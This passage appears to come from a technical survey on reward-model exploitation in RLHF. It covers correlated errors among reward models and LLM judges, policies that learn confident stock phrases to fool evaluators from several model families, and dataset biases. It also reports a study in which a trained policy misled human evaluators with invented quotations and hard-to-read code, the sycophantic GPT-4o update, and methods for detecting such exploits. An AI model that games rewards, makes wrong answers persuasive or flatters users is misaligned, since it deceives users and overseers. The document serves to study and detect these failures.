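Optimisation makes matters worse than these averages suggest, because it looks for the responses with the largest errors. Afrin and Shihab calculate how far best-of-n can go wrong when it picks the response with the highest average score from several models. Let v be the variance of the average's error, as calculated above. Leaving aside any constant offset for the prompt, the average overrates the chosen response by at most √(2v log n) in expectation. The expected loss of true quality, compared with the best of the n responses, is at most

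2√(2v log n)

The square root describes how fast the largest of n random errors can grow as n increases. The factor of 2 accounts for the models both overrating the response they pick and underrating the one they should have picked. For five models and n = 16, the limit on the loss is 2.1 standard deviations of a single model's error if the errors are independent, and 3.9 if ρₑ = 0.6. At that correlation, adding more models cannot lower the limit below 3.6.

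The result assumes that the candidates come from a fixed distribution on which the errors average zero. It also assumes that large errors are no more common than under a normal distribution with variance v, which a correlation measured on ordinary responses cannot establish. Afrin and Shihab extend the result to searches that react to earlier scores, provided both assumptions still hold given everything the search has seen. Reinforcement learning can easily break that condition by moving the policy towards text that the models overrate on average. The limit is also loose, since the actual loss never exceeded 12% of it in simulations with normal errors.

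Afrin and Shihab also tested four real reward models, two built on DeBERTa, one on Gemma and one on Mistral. The four were equivalent to about 1.5 independent models. With 32 candidates per prompt from a small language model, moving from one reward model to all four cut the overrating of the chosen response from 1.19 to 0.80 on a standardised scale. The loss of quality fell much less, from 1.80 to 1.62. The researchers measured quality with a single held-out reward model, and this method can't distinguish that model's errors from errors shared by the four, so the true number of independent models may be somewhat above 1.5.

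One attempt to turn the theory into a guarantee for mathematics problems used measured errors instead of assumed ones. With 80 pairs of responses, the allowance for sampling error was about 0.61, while the estimated variance was about 0.017, so the guarantee was valid but too loose to be useful. A useful guarantee would have needed roughly 100,000 pairs.

### How correlated errors are in practice

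Most estimates of error correlation come from language models that answer questions or judge pairs of responses where the right answer is known. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) analysed 349 models on one public leaderboard and 71 on another. When two models both got a multiple-choice question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time on the first leaderboard (random choice would give 13%) and 60% of the time on the second (random choice would give 33%). Models from the same company agreed more, but so did more accurate models, whoever made them. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no published link between them.

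Such agreement greatly reduces the value of a panel. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, and counted the majority answer of 100 people as correct. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine were equivalent to 2.2 independent judges. A panel of any size with that correlation would be equivalent to at most 2.6. On preference pairs from RewardBench, the nine were equivalent to 2.0. Choosing models from different families helped little, since errors correlated at 0.44 within families and 0.39 between them. Each of the three most correlated pairs combined models from two different families.

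A majority vote may be less accurate than the best single model on the panel. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, and the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions. The models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

People's errors seem to be less correlated than models' errors. Kohli estimates that ten human answers were worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent ones, depending on the dataset. But the majority answer of those same people was treated as correct, so a bias that most of them shared was not counted as an error. The estimate is therefore weak evidence about whether a new pool of raters would share the old pool's biases.

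Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured how strongly errors correlate between language models that judge preference pairs. Two judges trained from the same Qwen model with different seeds had an error correlation of 0.36 to 0.39, while different small open models averaged 0.24. These results fit the order in the first table. But GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 come from three different companies, and their errors correlated at 0.56, so the three together provide only as much evidence as 1.4 independent judges. Question difficulty does not seem to explain the high correlation among these leading models, because it hardly changed when the researchers adjusted for how difficult each pair was for the small models.

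A comparison model has to be accurate as well as independent, since a judge that chose at random would be more independent than any real model. The errors of a leading model and a small open one correlated at only 0.07, but the small judges were right on about two-thirds of the pairs, compared with about nine-tenths for the leading ones. If a weak reward model gives an exploit no bonus, it may be robust to the exploit, or it may not respond to that feature of the text at all.

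Pairwise correlations can also understate how often a whole panel fails together. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) found that 67 models from 21 providers were all wrong on 5.2% of questions, while a statistical model fitted to the pairwise correlations predicted 2.3%. These joint failures are rare in ordinary use, but a policy trained against the panel would be rewarded for finding them.

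There is less evidence on reward models themselves. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) had ten open reward models score every token in their vocabularies (about 128,000 to 256,000 tokens each) as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The rankings of every pair of models correlated positively, but some correlations were much stronger than others. Two factors together explained 80% of this variation: whether the two models shared a base model, and how close they were on the RewardBench leaderboard. The ten models came from only five developers and two base families, so a test that used all of them would have far fewer than ten independent measurements.

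Two of the ten models came from the same developer. The one built on Gemma ranked "LOVE" first and the one built on Llama ranked "freedom" first, but both gave very low scores to some words for minority groups. Christian and colleagues suspect that such words appear disproportionately in the rejected responses of preference datasets. If so, the two models share a bias from their training data despite their different base models.

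### Optimising against four families at once

All these correlations come from text that nobody had optimised against the panel. Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, trained a policy against evaluators from several model families together. They used school mathematics problems because a program can check the answers. The policy, built on Qwen3-4B, wrote a solution, and the reward was the log probability that an evaluator assigned to "Yes" when asked "Is the answer correct?"

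At first the policy served as its own evaluator. Its accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%, but after much longer training, accuracy collapsed while the reward kept rising. By then the solutions were full of empty phrases such as "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer", or repeatedly stated the final answer.

The researchers then averaged the rewards from four evaluators: the policy itself and fixed models from the Llama, SmolLM and Mistral families. The reward rose more smoothly, but accuracy collapsed again, and the policy settled on stock phrases that most of the evaluators accepted. A fault in a single evaluator is unlikely to explain this, because the reward was a log probability, which cannot rise above zero but can fall far below it. A firm "No" from any of the four would have pulled the average down sharply.

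These evaluators were general language models answering a question, and reward models trained on comparisons might not share their weakness for confident assertions. Still, the experiment shows that a policy can find an exploit that works across model families without anyone designing it to. Rentschler and Roberts had more success with outside information, as the collapse largely disappeared when they included the true answer in 1% of the evaluation prompts.

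### When a dataset's bias looks adversarial

The opposite mistake is to call an exploit adversarial because distant models resist it. For example, Hahm and colleagues tested nine models on matched pairs of responses with and without the word "AI". The five models trained on the skewed comparisons preferred the response with "AI" in 62.6% to 96.8% of pairs. Four outside reward models preferred it in only 12.9% to 30.3%.

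A developer who had trained one of the five models and checked it against the other four would see the advantage of "AI" disappear. The developer might blame a quirk of that network and retrain it with a new seed, but the new model would learn the same bias from the same data. Three of the five used methods designed to resist reward hacking. The most biased model, at 96.8%, used a method called WARM, which averages the weights of several reward models fine-tuned from the same starting point. Averaging keeps what all the runs learned from the data, which may be why the model's preference was so consistent.

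The bias also carried over to new base models. Hahm and colleagues trained reward models from Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.2-3B on the same skewed comparisons and optimised a policy against each. The share of responses mentioning "AI" rose from 10.0% to 21.4% with Qwen and from 11.0% to 15.0% with Llama. In a separate test, best-of-n amplified the word even when only 5% of the comparisons in the dataset were skewed.

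In best-of-n, the higher quality of the policy's responses with "AI" far outweighed the outside models' penalty for the word. On matched pairs, the outside model Skywork-Reward gave an average of 3.2 to responses with "AI" and 7.7 to those without. On the responses that the policy wrote for best-of-n, the averages were −6.3 with the word and −37.4 without. The word lowered the score by about half a standard deviation on the matched pairs and seemed to raise it by about two standard deviations on the policy's own responses. When Hahm and colleagues trained another policy whose responses were about equally good with and without the word, best-of-n no longer made the word more common.

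Even the matched pairs are not perfectly matched. GPT-4.1-mini wrote both versions and was told to use "AI" frequently in one while keeping helpfulness, safety and length the same. Forcing a word into a text repeatedly tends to make the text slightly worse, which would explain why the outside models chose the "AI" version only 13% to 30% of the time. The biased models should therefore be compared with that range rather than with 50%. By that standard, even the model that chose the "AI" version 62.6% of the time was strongly biased.

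### Varying data and initialisation separately

Two reward models downloaded from different developers usually differ in both base model and training data. If an exploit works on one and not the other, the comparison doesn't show which difference is responsible. A crossed design separates the two by using a reward model for every combination of base model and dataset. The simplest version has two base models, A and B, and two preference datasets, 1 and 2, with the same training settings throughout and several seeds per combination. Suppose the target is one of the A1 models, meaning base model A trained on dataset 1. All the models score the same matched pairs, in which one member has the suspected feature and the other doesn't.

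| Models that overrate the feature | Likely source of the error |
|---|---|
| Only the target, not the other A1 seeds | One training run |
| The other A1 seeds, but no other combination | The combination of base model A and dataset 1 |
| A1 and A2 | Base model A |
| A1 and B1 | Dataset 1 |
| All four combinations | Something common to all of them, or the feature really is an improvement |

Results will rarely be all or nothing, so it helps to calculate the size of each effect. Let G be the average rise in score caused by the feature, in standard deviations. The dataset effect is [(G for A1 + G for B1) − (G for A2 + G for B2)] / 2, and the base-model effect is [(G for A1 + G for A2) − (G for B1 + G for B2)] / 2. If G is 1.0 for A1, 0.8 for B1, −0.3 for A2 and −0.5 for B2, the dataset effect is 1.3 and the base-model effect is 0.2. The A1 average should exclude the target, because the exploit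 was selected for its high score on that model.

In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) used nearly this design. They trained reward models from Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B, with the same settings, on one of two datasets that shared no comparisons. Then they checked how highly each model ranked words about individual achievement, such as "success", and words about relationships, such as "family". The Llama models leaned towards achievement and the Gemma models towards relationships, and changing the dataset made little difference. The base models' word probabilities showed the same contrast before any preference training.

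The gap shrank early in training and then stayed roughly constant. Training on more comparisons made it smaller, but removing most of it took about 100,000. Reward models built on Qwen still differed from those built on the other two families after that many. The experiment used one-word answers and fixed random seeds, so it provides little evidence about longer responses or variation between runs.

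In this experiment the base model mattered more than the dataset, while in Hahm and colleagues' experiment the bias carried over to another base model trained on the same dataset. This is plausibly because the comparisons contained different amounts of information about each feature. In the "AI" experiment, the comparisons strongly favoured the word. Ordinary preference data probably contain little about whether love is greater than freedom, so a reward model relies on what it learned in pretraining. Whether a new model family or a new dataset is the more independent choice therefore depends on the exploit.

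A dataset also combines a set of responses with a set of raters, and a fuller design would vary the two separately. The preference for "AI" came from the responses, since the judge preferred matched responses without the word. Having new raters label the same responses would have left that bias in place, while having the same judge label responses from a different policy should have removed it. One would expect the reverse for flattery. If the same kind of rater labelled both datasets, a taste those raters share will raise the scores in all four combinations, as a real improvement would.

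## Asking whether people also prefer the exploit

If many different reward models score a feature highly, it may be a real improvement, or the models may share a bias with people or make an error that people don't. Adding more models won't show which is true, so the next step is to ask people. The basic test is to show people responses with and without the feature and check whether they choose the same ones as the reward model. The results are easy to misread. People may reject a feature that every model trained on a popular dataset rewards, so their rejection doesn't prove that an exploit is adversarial. They may also approve of responses that are wrong.

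### Matched pairs and blind votes

Since an optimised response differs from an ordinary one in many ways at once, this test also uses matched pairs.

1. Name the suspected feature and collect responses to a range of prompts.
2. Rewrite each response to make a matched pair.
3. Show each pair to several people in random order, without telling them which response has the feature, and let them answer "tie".
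4. Take the majority vote on each pair.
5. Score the same pairs with the reward model and compare its choices with the votes.

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, define two measures for the last step. For pair i, let Δsᵢ be the reward model's score for the response with the feature minus its score for the response without it. The skew is the share of the N pairs on which the model favours the feature:

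Skew = (1/N) Σ 1[Δsᵢ > 0]

Here 1[…] equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. Putting the majority vote in place of the model's choice gives the human skew. The miscalibration is the share of pairs on which the model and the majority disagree:

Miscalibration = (1/N) Σ | 1[Δsᵢ > 0] − 1[the majority prefers the feature in pair i] |

If people prefer the list in 90% of pairs, a good reward model's skew should be about 90% too, not 50%. But equal skews aren't enough, because the model and the people might favour the feature on different pairs. Suppose each favours it on 50 of 100 pairs. The miscalibration is 0% if those are the same 50 pairs and 100% if they have no pairs in common.

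If the model's choices were independent of people's, the miscalibration would be p(1 − h) + h(1 − p), where p is the model skew and h is the human skew. This is 50% whenever people are evenly split, but only 18% when p and h are both 90%. A low miscalibration is therefore weak evidence that the model's choices track people's when nearly everyone prefers the same side.

Neither measure reflects how large the score differences are. A reward model that gives every list a bonus of 0.01 has a skew of 100%, even though a policy would gain almost nothing by exploiting it. The average Δs is therefore also worth reporting, in standard deviations of the model's ordinary scores.

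### Rewriting twice

Researchers usually have a language model make the pairs, and it rarely changes only what they asked it to change. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) demonstrate this with film reviews in *RATE*. They added typos to reviews that began with a vowel, then measured how much the opening vowel, which should be irrelevant, affected a reward model's score. When GPT-4o rewrote a review to begin with a consonant, it also corrected the typos. One review's score rose from −7.6 to −5.6 after the rewrite, so the opening vowel appeared to lower the score by two points.

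Their remedy is to rewrite the rewrite. GPT-4o turned the corrected review back into one that began with a vowel, and this version, still free of typos, also scored −5.6. Both members of the new pair had been through the rewriter, so the correction of typos cancelled out and the estimated effect was zero. Write Re(y, 1) for a rewrite of y that has the feature and Re(y, 0) for one that lacks it. If the original response has the feature, the method (also called RATE) estimates its effect as

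r(x, Re(Re(y, 0), 1)) − r(x, Re(y, 0))

and if the original lacks the feature, as

r(x, Re(y, 1)) − r(x, Re(Re(y, 1), 0))

averaged over many responses. As the researchers increased the share of misspelt words, the estimate from single rewrites drifted further below zero, and so did a plain comparison of the original reviews. The estimate from double rewrites stayed close to zero.

Reber and colleagues prove that the method is right on average under two assumptions. The rewriter's side effects must not depend on whether it adds or removes the feature, and the reward model must add the value of those side effects to the value of the feature. Length may well break the first assumption, since a rewriter can add claims when it lengthens a response and drop some when it shortens one. When Reber and colleagues applied RATE to several leading reward models, they found a much smaller effect of length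 than a comparison of unmatched responses had suggested. They think much of the reported "length bias" may be an artefact of such comparisons.

The starting point also matters, because removing a feature from responses that have it and adding it to responses that lack it can give quite different averages. To study an exploit, one should start from the policy's own outputs, remove the feature and then put it back. But the rewriter may put back a milder version. For example, a policy may have learned to open every answer with four sentences of praise, while GPT-4o, asked to be more agreeable, adds one. The pairs would then test ordinary politeness rather than the exploit.

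### Five features judged by people and by models

Bharadwaj and colleagues used RATE to make 100 pairs of responses for each of five features: length, structure (mainly lists), jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. GPT-4o wrote all the responses. For length, structure and jargon, the prompts were ordinary questions from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare the answers of two chatbots. For sycophancy, the researchers generated questions that expressed an opinion, and for vagueness they used research questions about language technology.

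Each pair received three judgements. Participants recruited online in the United States and Britain judged the pairs for four of the features and had to give a short written reason for each choice. Nobody judged more than three pairs per feature. The vagueness pairs required specialist knowledge, so three of the researchers judged them. They knew the hypothesis and could probably recognise the vague version, so their votes weren't really blind.

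The researchers compared the votes with the choices of four reward models (two built on Gemma and two on Llama) and three language models acting as judges (GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro). On average, the reward models disagreed with the human majority on 39.4% of pairs. The figure was only about 15% for structure, but over 50% for vagueness and for jargon.

People preferred the version with more jargon in 20.9% of pairs, and the reward models preferred it in 47.5%. If their choices were unrelated, these skews would make them disagree on about 49% of pairs. A miscalibration above 50% therefore means that the reward models' choices on jargon were no help in predicting people's. For length, the human skew was 33.7% and the reward models' was 60.1%.

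The good result for structure is less reassuring than it looks. The reward models chose the structured response 89.5% of the time, and people did so about equally often. Unrelated choices would then disagree on 19% of pairs, not far above the 15% observed. The models shared people's general liking for lists, but there is little sign that they could tell when people would rather have prose. (The instruction for removing lists, as printed in the paper's appendix, is a copy of the one for removing sycophancy. This is probably just a printing error, since a rewriter that followed it would have left the lists in both versions.)

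For sycophancy, the reward models chose the more agreeable response slightly less often than people did, but still disagreed with the majority on about 41% of pairs. The language-model judges chose the more agreeable response 75% to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people. A developer who replaced the human panel with a language model would have greatly overestimated how much these participants liked sycophancy.

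Bharadwaj and colleagues also measured how strongly the difference in a feature between two responses correlated with which one was preferred. Averaged over the five features, the correlation was −0.12 for people, who were slightly less likely to choose the response with more of the feature, and +0.36 for a reward model, which was noticeably more likely to choose it.

### How much 100 pairs can settle

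If a proportion p comes from N pairs, its standard error is √(p(1 − p)/N). For p = 0.5 and N = 100 this is 5 percentage points, so a 95% interval extends about 10 points in each direction. Bharadwaj and colleagues excluded pairs that ended in a tie or a three-way split, which left 91 pairs for jargon and 89 for length. The 95% interval for the human skew is about 13% to 29% for jargon and 24% to 44% for length. Both intervals lie below 50%, so people's dislike of these features is unlikely to be due to chance.

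A model's skew and the human skew come from the same N pairs, so their difference, d, needs another formula. Its standard error is √((m − d²)/N), where m is the miscalibration. For jargon, d is 0.27 and m is about 0.5, so the interval for a single reward model would run from about 13 to 40 points. Averaging four models gives a somewhat more precise result. A sample this size can detect a 27-point gap, but not a small one. With a miscalibration of 40%, a developer would need about 300 pairs for an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point gap.

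The votes themselves are also noisy. The last column below follows from the agreement rates that Bharadwaj and colleagues report.

| Feature | Pairs with a clear majority | Pairs on which all three judges agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | 98 | 57% |
| Structure | 95 | 42% |
| Jargon | 91 | 32% |
| Sycophancy | 85 | 22% |
| Length | 89 | 16% |

Three people voting at random would all agree 25% of the time, or somewhat less often if they sometimes answered "tie". So on length and sycophancy, the majority vote on any single pair is not much better than chance. This noise pulls the human skew towards 50% and raises the miscalibration, since even a perfect reward model can't predict random votes. A second panel could judge the same pairs, and the rate at which the two panels disagree would roughly indicate how much miscalibration to expect from noise alone.

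### Why rejection doesn't make an exploit adversarial

People rejected most of the jargon, but the reward models' preference for it was not a quirk of one network. All four were trained on the Skywork preference dataset, and Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 of its comparisons. The labels favoured the structured response in 65.5% of pairs where only one response was structured, and the response with jargon in 54.4% of pairs where only one contained it.

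Under the Bradley-Terry model, a 65.5% preference corresponds to an advantage of log(0.655/0.345), or 0.64 points, and a 54.4% preference corresponds to 0.18 points. The advantage for jargon is small, but a reward model that learned it would score the jargon version higher whenever two responses were otherwise equal.

Labels can favour jargon even though people reject it on matched pairs, probably because jargon in ordinary data comes along with other things. An answer full of technical terms may also be better informed, and a rater who chooses it may be choosing the information. The same is probably true of length. *From Lists to Emojis* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) examined nearly 50,000 comparisons by Chatbot Arena users and found that the winning responses averaged 192 words and the losing ones 160. On matched pairs, where the extra words add little, people chose the longer response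 only a third of the time. The label records only which response won, so a reward model may learn to reward length instead of the content that came with it.

The imbalance in the labels alone doesn't prove that it caused the reward models' bias, but the same study by Zhang, Xiong and colleagues provides more direct evidence. They removed every response containing a list from a preference dataset and trained a reward model on the rest. It preferred the list in 51% of matched pairs. When they added comparisons in which the list always won, amounting to 0.7% of the data, the figure rose to 77.5%. A slight imbalance in a large dataset could plausibly have a similar effect.

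Several reward models thus overrate jargon, apparently because of their data, while people mostly reject it. This makes jargon a systematic exploit, specifically a shared extrapolation error. The bias towards the word "AI" was similar, since the judge whose rankings produced the bias rejected the word on matched pairs.

If people reject the exploit, that rules out their liking the feature for its own sake, at least in the form and amount tested. A developer still has to score the pairs with other reward models to find out whether the error is limited to one network or one dataset, or is more widespread. People also rejected most of the gibberish and unpunctuated text that Bukharin and colleagues' search had found, but those exploits were identified as adversarial because they mostly failed to transfer. It is unclear whether reward models trained on a different dataset would also reward jargon,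 because all four models shared the same one.

### Wrong answers that people accept

An exploit may still be bad even if people prefer it. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen, Zhong and colleagues tested this by asking people to judge a policy's outputs before and after reinforcement learning, on tasks with known correct answers.

In the question-answering task, the policy chose between two answers to a question about a passage and wrote an argument for its choice. Thirty-five evaluators, many of them teachers, writers or editors, had three minutes to decide which answer was right. They could consult the passage, but it was about 5,000 tokens long. In the programming task, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run their own tests. The researchers sampled 250 questions for each task and didn't tell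 the evaluators which version of the policy had produced an output. Three to five readers with no time limit determined the correct answers to the reading questions, and an average of 34 tests per problem determined whether the programs were correct.

| Task and training reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong outputs that evaluators accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward model for this task | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
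| Questions, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Approval rose in all three settings, while correctness barely changed. With the task-specific reward model, the evaluators did worse than chance. The last column covers only questions that the policy got wrong both before and after training, so the increase can't come from a change in which questions it failed. Carelessness doesn't explain the increase either, since on the programs, evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained policy's outputs (558 seconds, against 540) and wrote slightly more tests.

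After training, the policy's invented quotations and statistics were more convincing, its arguments for wrong answers contradicted themselves less often, and its programs were harder to read. Evaluators who couldn't follow the code relied on a few tests of their own, which faulty programs often passed. The programming reward was designed to imitate this habit by rewarding any program that passed the two easiest tests. Evaluators' verdicts correlated more strongly with this reward (0.59) than with true correctness (0.49), so they largely measured whether a program looked right on easy inputs.

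*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, by Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, raises a serious objection to part of this work. Their review of the code found that the question-answering experiment cut passages so short during training that, by GPT-4o's assessment, roughly 86% to 88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. This gave the policy little chance to be right. The reward models did not receive the passage, so they could score only how good an argument sounded.

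Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training with the general reward model, using full passages, a newer base model and step-by-step reasoning. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the reward hacking disappeared. When they cut the passages again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance, although it no longer fell as the reward rose. They retested only one of the three settings and did not repeat the human evaluation. In a reply included in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF?*, Wen and colleagues defended the design. They wrote that many developers cut long texts to save computation, and that a reward model without the passage resembles a person who has no time to check it.

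The objection greatly weakens the claim that ordinary RLHF teaches models to mislead people, but it doesn't change how people judged the outputs. Evaluators with relevant experience, who were paid more for correct verdicts, accepted many more wrong answers from one version of the policy than from the other. An exploit can therefore win a blind human vote and still be wrong, however the policy came to produce it. The missing passages help explain why, because a person with three minutes to check a long text is in nearly the same position as a reward model that isn't given the text, and both end up rating answers by how convincing the argument sounds.

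### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Something similar happened in a commercial product. On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. Four days later it began withdrawing the update because the model had become too sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the company's own account. Among other changes, OpenAI had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of responses. It believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. Before the release, the automated evaluations looked good and a small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it, but some of the company's expert testers felt that the model's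 behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI had no specific evaluation for sycophancy among its release tests, and it went ahead because of the positive response from users, which it later called the wrong decision. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

This was most likely rater bias. Users who like agreement supplied part of the reward, and users with the same taste then took part in the test, so the test couldn't detect the problem. The testers who felt uneasy specialized in how the model should behave and judged it by a different standard.

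However, the user test did not isolate the effect of sycophancy. It compared two whole models, and the update also included changes to memory and more recent data. Users might have liked the new version for those reasons and put up with the flattery. Only matched pairs, or two models that differed only in sycophancy, could have separated these explanations. OpenAI was also cautious about the role of the thumbs ratings, describing its account as an early assessment and saying that each change had looked beneficial individually.

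### How people rate agreeable answers

Controlled experiments on sycophancy have since supported part of this reading. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports two, with 1,604 participants in total. In one, people imagined themselves in a personal conflict from a Reddit forum whose users had judged the narrator to be in the wrong. They then read an AI response that either took the narrator's side or agreed with the forum. In the other, people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that was either sycophantic or not.

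In both experiments, participants rated the quality of the sycophantic responses about 9% higher and trusted the model more. The sycophantic responses also made them more certain they were in the right, by 62% in the first experiment and 25% in the second, and less willing to repair the relationship, by 28% and 10%. A preference test would have recorded only the higher ratings. The forum's verdict is also a human opinion, but it came from people with no stake in the conflict, so it is a useful check on participants taking the narrator's part.

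*Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) gave GPT-5.4-mini four personas. One put accuracy before agreement, one had no special instructions, and two were sycophantic to different degrees. All four did about equally well on ordinary knowledge questions. A simulated user then repeatedly argued for a wrong answer. The accurate persona was still right 81.9% of the time, the persona with no special instructions 59.6%, the mildly sycophantic one 44.7% and the strongly sycophantic one 8.7%.

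Two hundred people then each discussed public policy with one of the four versions. On five-point scales, they rated the accurate persona 3.66 on average for respect and the strongly sycophantic one 4.47. The accurate persona also scored lower than the plain model on satisfaction and trust. The two sycophantic personas did no better than the plain model, which was already quite sycophantic. Naveed and Fain point out that the personas differed in tone as well as in willingness to agree, so participants may have objected to bluntness. They also measured accuracy and approval on different tasks. Their results therefore show that the most reliable version received the lowest ratings, but not that people prefer false answers.

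In *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (Yu and Rau, 2026), about 1,000 people read responses to workplace and personal conflicts. The responses ranged from critical to effusive praise. Trust in the AI and its perceived competence first rose with validation and then fell. This may not conflict with Naveed and Fain's finding that even the strongly sycophantic persona was well liked, because in their benchmark tests that persona validated users no more often than the milder one (about 94% for both). It differed mainly in accepting users' assumptions and abandoning correct answers. Perhaps people notice and dislike effusive praise but don't notice when a model gives in to them.

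If trust does rise and then fall, the same feature can be rater bias in moderation and shared extrapolation error in excess. People would then prefer the feature in a test on mildly agreeable responses but not in a test on effusive ones. Bharadwaj and colleagues told their rewriter not to overdo the feature, and their participants were about evenly split. Human votes are informative about an exploit only if the response pairs contain as much of the feature as the policy produces.

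### Experts, more time and answer keys

To distinguish rater bias from a real improvement, experimenters need a second panel with some advantage over the ordinary raters, such as expertise, more time or access to the correct answer. The table gives the most likely interpretation of each combination of the two panels' preferences, for a feature that the reward model scores highly.

| Ordinary raters | Better-informed judges | Most likely reading |
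|---|---|---|
| Reject it | Reject it | An error in the reward model, which may or may not be shared by others |
| Prefer it | Reject it | Rater bias |
| Prefer it | Prefer it | A real improvement, or a taste that both panels share |
| Reject it | Prefer it | The reward model may be right, and the feature may not be an exploit |

The last row is easy to forget. A reward model trained on experts' labels might score a blunt correction highly while ordinary users mark it down, as they did with the accurate persona. A developer who treated the users' judgment as the truth would then change a reward model that was working.

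More time helps people who could find the error but don't get round to it, and expertise helps those who wouldn't recognise it however long they looked. An answer key removes the need for judgement, but only for questions with a definite answer. A developer could give the same pairs of responses to one group with three minutes and another with no limit, then show both groups the key. If the preference for the exploit disappears with more time, haste was the cause. If it disappears only once people see the key, they lacked the knowledge to judge. If they still prefer the exploiting response when they know it's wrong, it must appeal to them for some other reason. Wen and colleagues did not vary the time limit or the evaluators' ability, so their results can't show how much of the error came from haste.

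They also tried changing the reward by training a policy against the correct answers. Its accuracy improved, and its remaining mistakes misled evaluators far less often. An answer key can thus be useful in training as well as in testing, because the policy then gets no reward for making its mistakes convincing.

Most of the exploits that worry developers are in open-ended writing and advice, which have no answer key. The better-informed judges are then usually experts, who have tastes of their own. The three researchers who judged vagueness agreed with one another more than any other panel did, which could reflect their knowledge of the subject or a shared idea of what a good answer looks like. Outcomes can sometimes replace the key. Cheng and colleagues asked participants whether they would try to repair the relationship, and Naveed and Fain compared the emails people wrote with each persona's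 help. The accurate persona's feedback led people to add more words than the mildly sycophantic persona's did, but the finished emails' quality scores from an automated grader did not differ significantly.

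## Measuring how natural the exploiting text looks

Gibberish and flattery can both earn high scores, but only gibberish looks wrong at a glance. Attributing strange text to a quirk of one network and normal text to a shared bias often gives the wrong answer. This test does save a lot of work, because a computer can measure strangeness without human votes or extra reward models. But there are at least four ways to measure strangeness, and they can disagree about the same text.

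| Measure | What it compares | What it describes |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | The text with a language model's predictions | One response |
| KL divergence | The policy's probabilities with the reference policy's | A whole policy |
| Outlier detection | A reward model's internal representation of a response with its representations of ordinary ones | One response, or the share of unusual ones in a batch |
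| Human recognition | The text with what readers expect | One response |

### Perplexity

A language model gives every token a probability based on the tokens before it. For a response y of T tokens, the perplexity is

PPL(y | x) = exp( −(1/T) Σₜ log p(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁) )

If the model gives each token a probability of 1/8, the perplexity is 8, as if the model were choosing among eight equally likely tokens each time. Here p should come from the reference policy, since we want to know whether that policy would have written the text. Another language model would give different numbers, so an exploit's perplexity is only comparable with that of ordinary responses under the same model.

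Because perplexity is an average, it can hide a short burst of nonsense. Suppose a 1,000-token response has an ordinary perplexity of 7.4, and 20 of its tokens are replaced with gibberish to which the model gives a probability of e⁻¹⁰ each. The perplexity rises only to 8.7, which a slightly unusual topic might also produce. Over those 20 tokens alone, it is about 22,000. It is therefore better to calculate perplexity over a short sliding window and record the highest value.

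Repetition causes the opposite problem. A language model assigns high probability to a phrase that has already appeared several times, so a response that repeats one sentence ten times can have a much lower perplexity than the sentence alone. A filter that flags only high perplexity would miss it.

### KL divergence from the reference policy

Write π for the policy and π_ref for the reference policy. The KL divergence for a prompt is

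KL(π ‖ π_ref) = average, over responses y written by π, of log [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)]

With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. A response's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so its logarithm is the sum of the tokens' log probabilities. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, gives the difference log π(yₜ | …) − log π_ref(yₜ | …) as the usual estimate of the penalty at each token, before multiplying by the penalty's weight. The sum of these differences can be negative for a single response, but the true average over responses cannot.

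KL also depends on how varied the policy's outputs are, but perplexity does not. Suppose a policy always answers a certain prompt with the same fluent 200-token text, and the reference policy gives each of those tokens a probability of e⁻¹. The text's perplexity is only 2.7, so the text looks natural. But the KL divergence is 200 nats, because the reference policy spreads its probability over many other answers.

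A harmful change in style, on the other hand, can cost very little. If a policy raises the share of responses with some feature from p to q and changes nothing else, the KL divergence is

q log(q/p) + (1 − q) log((1 − q)/(1 − p))

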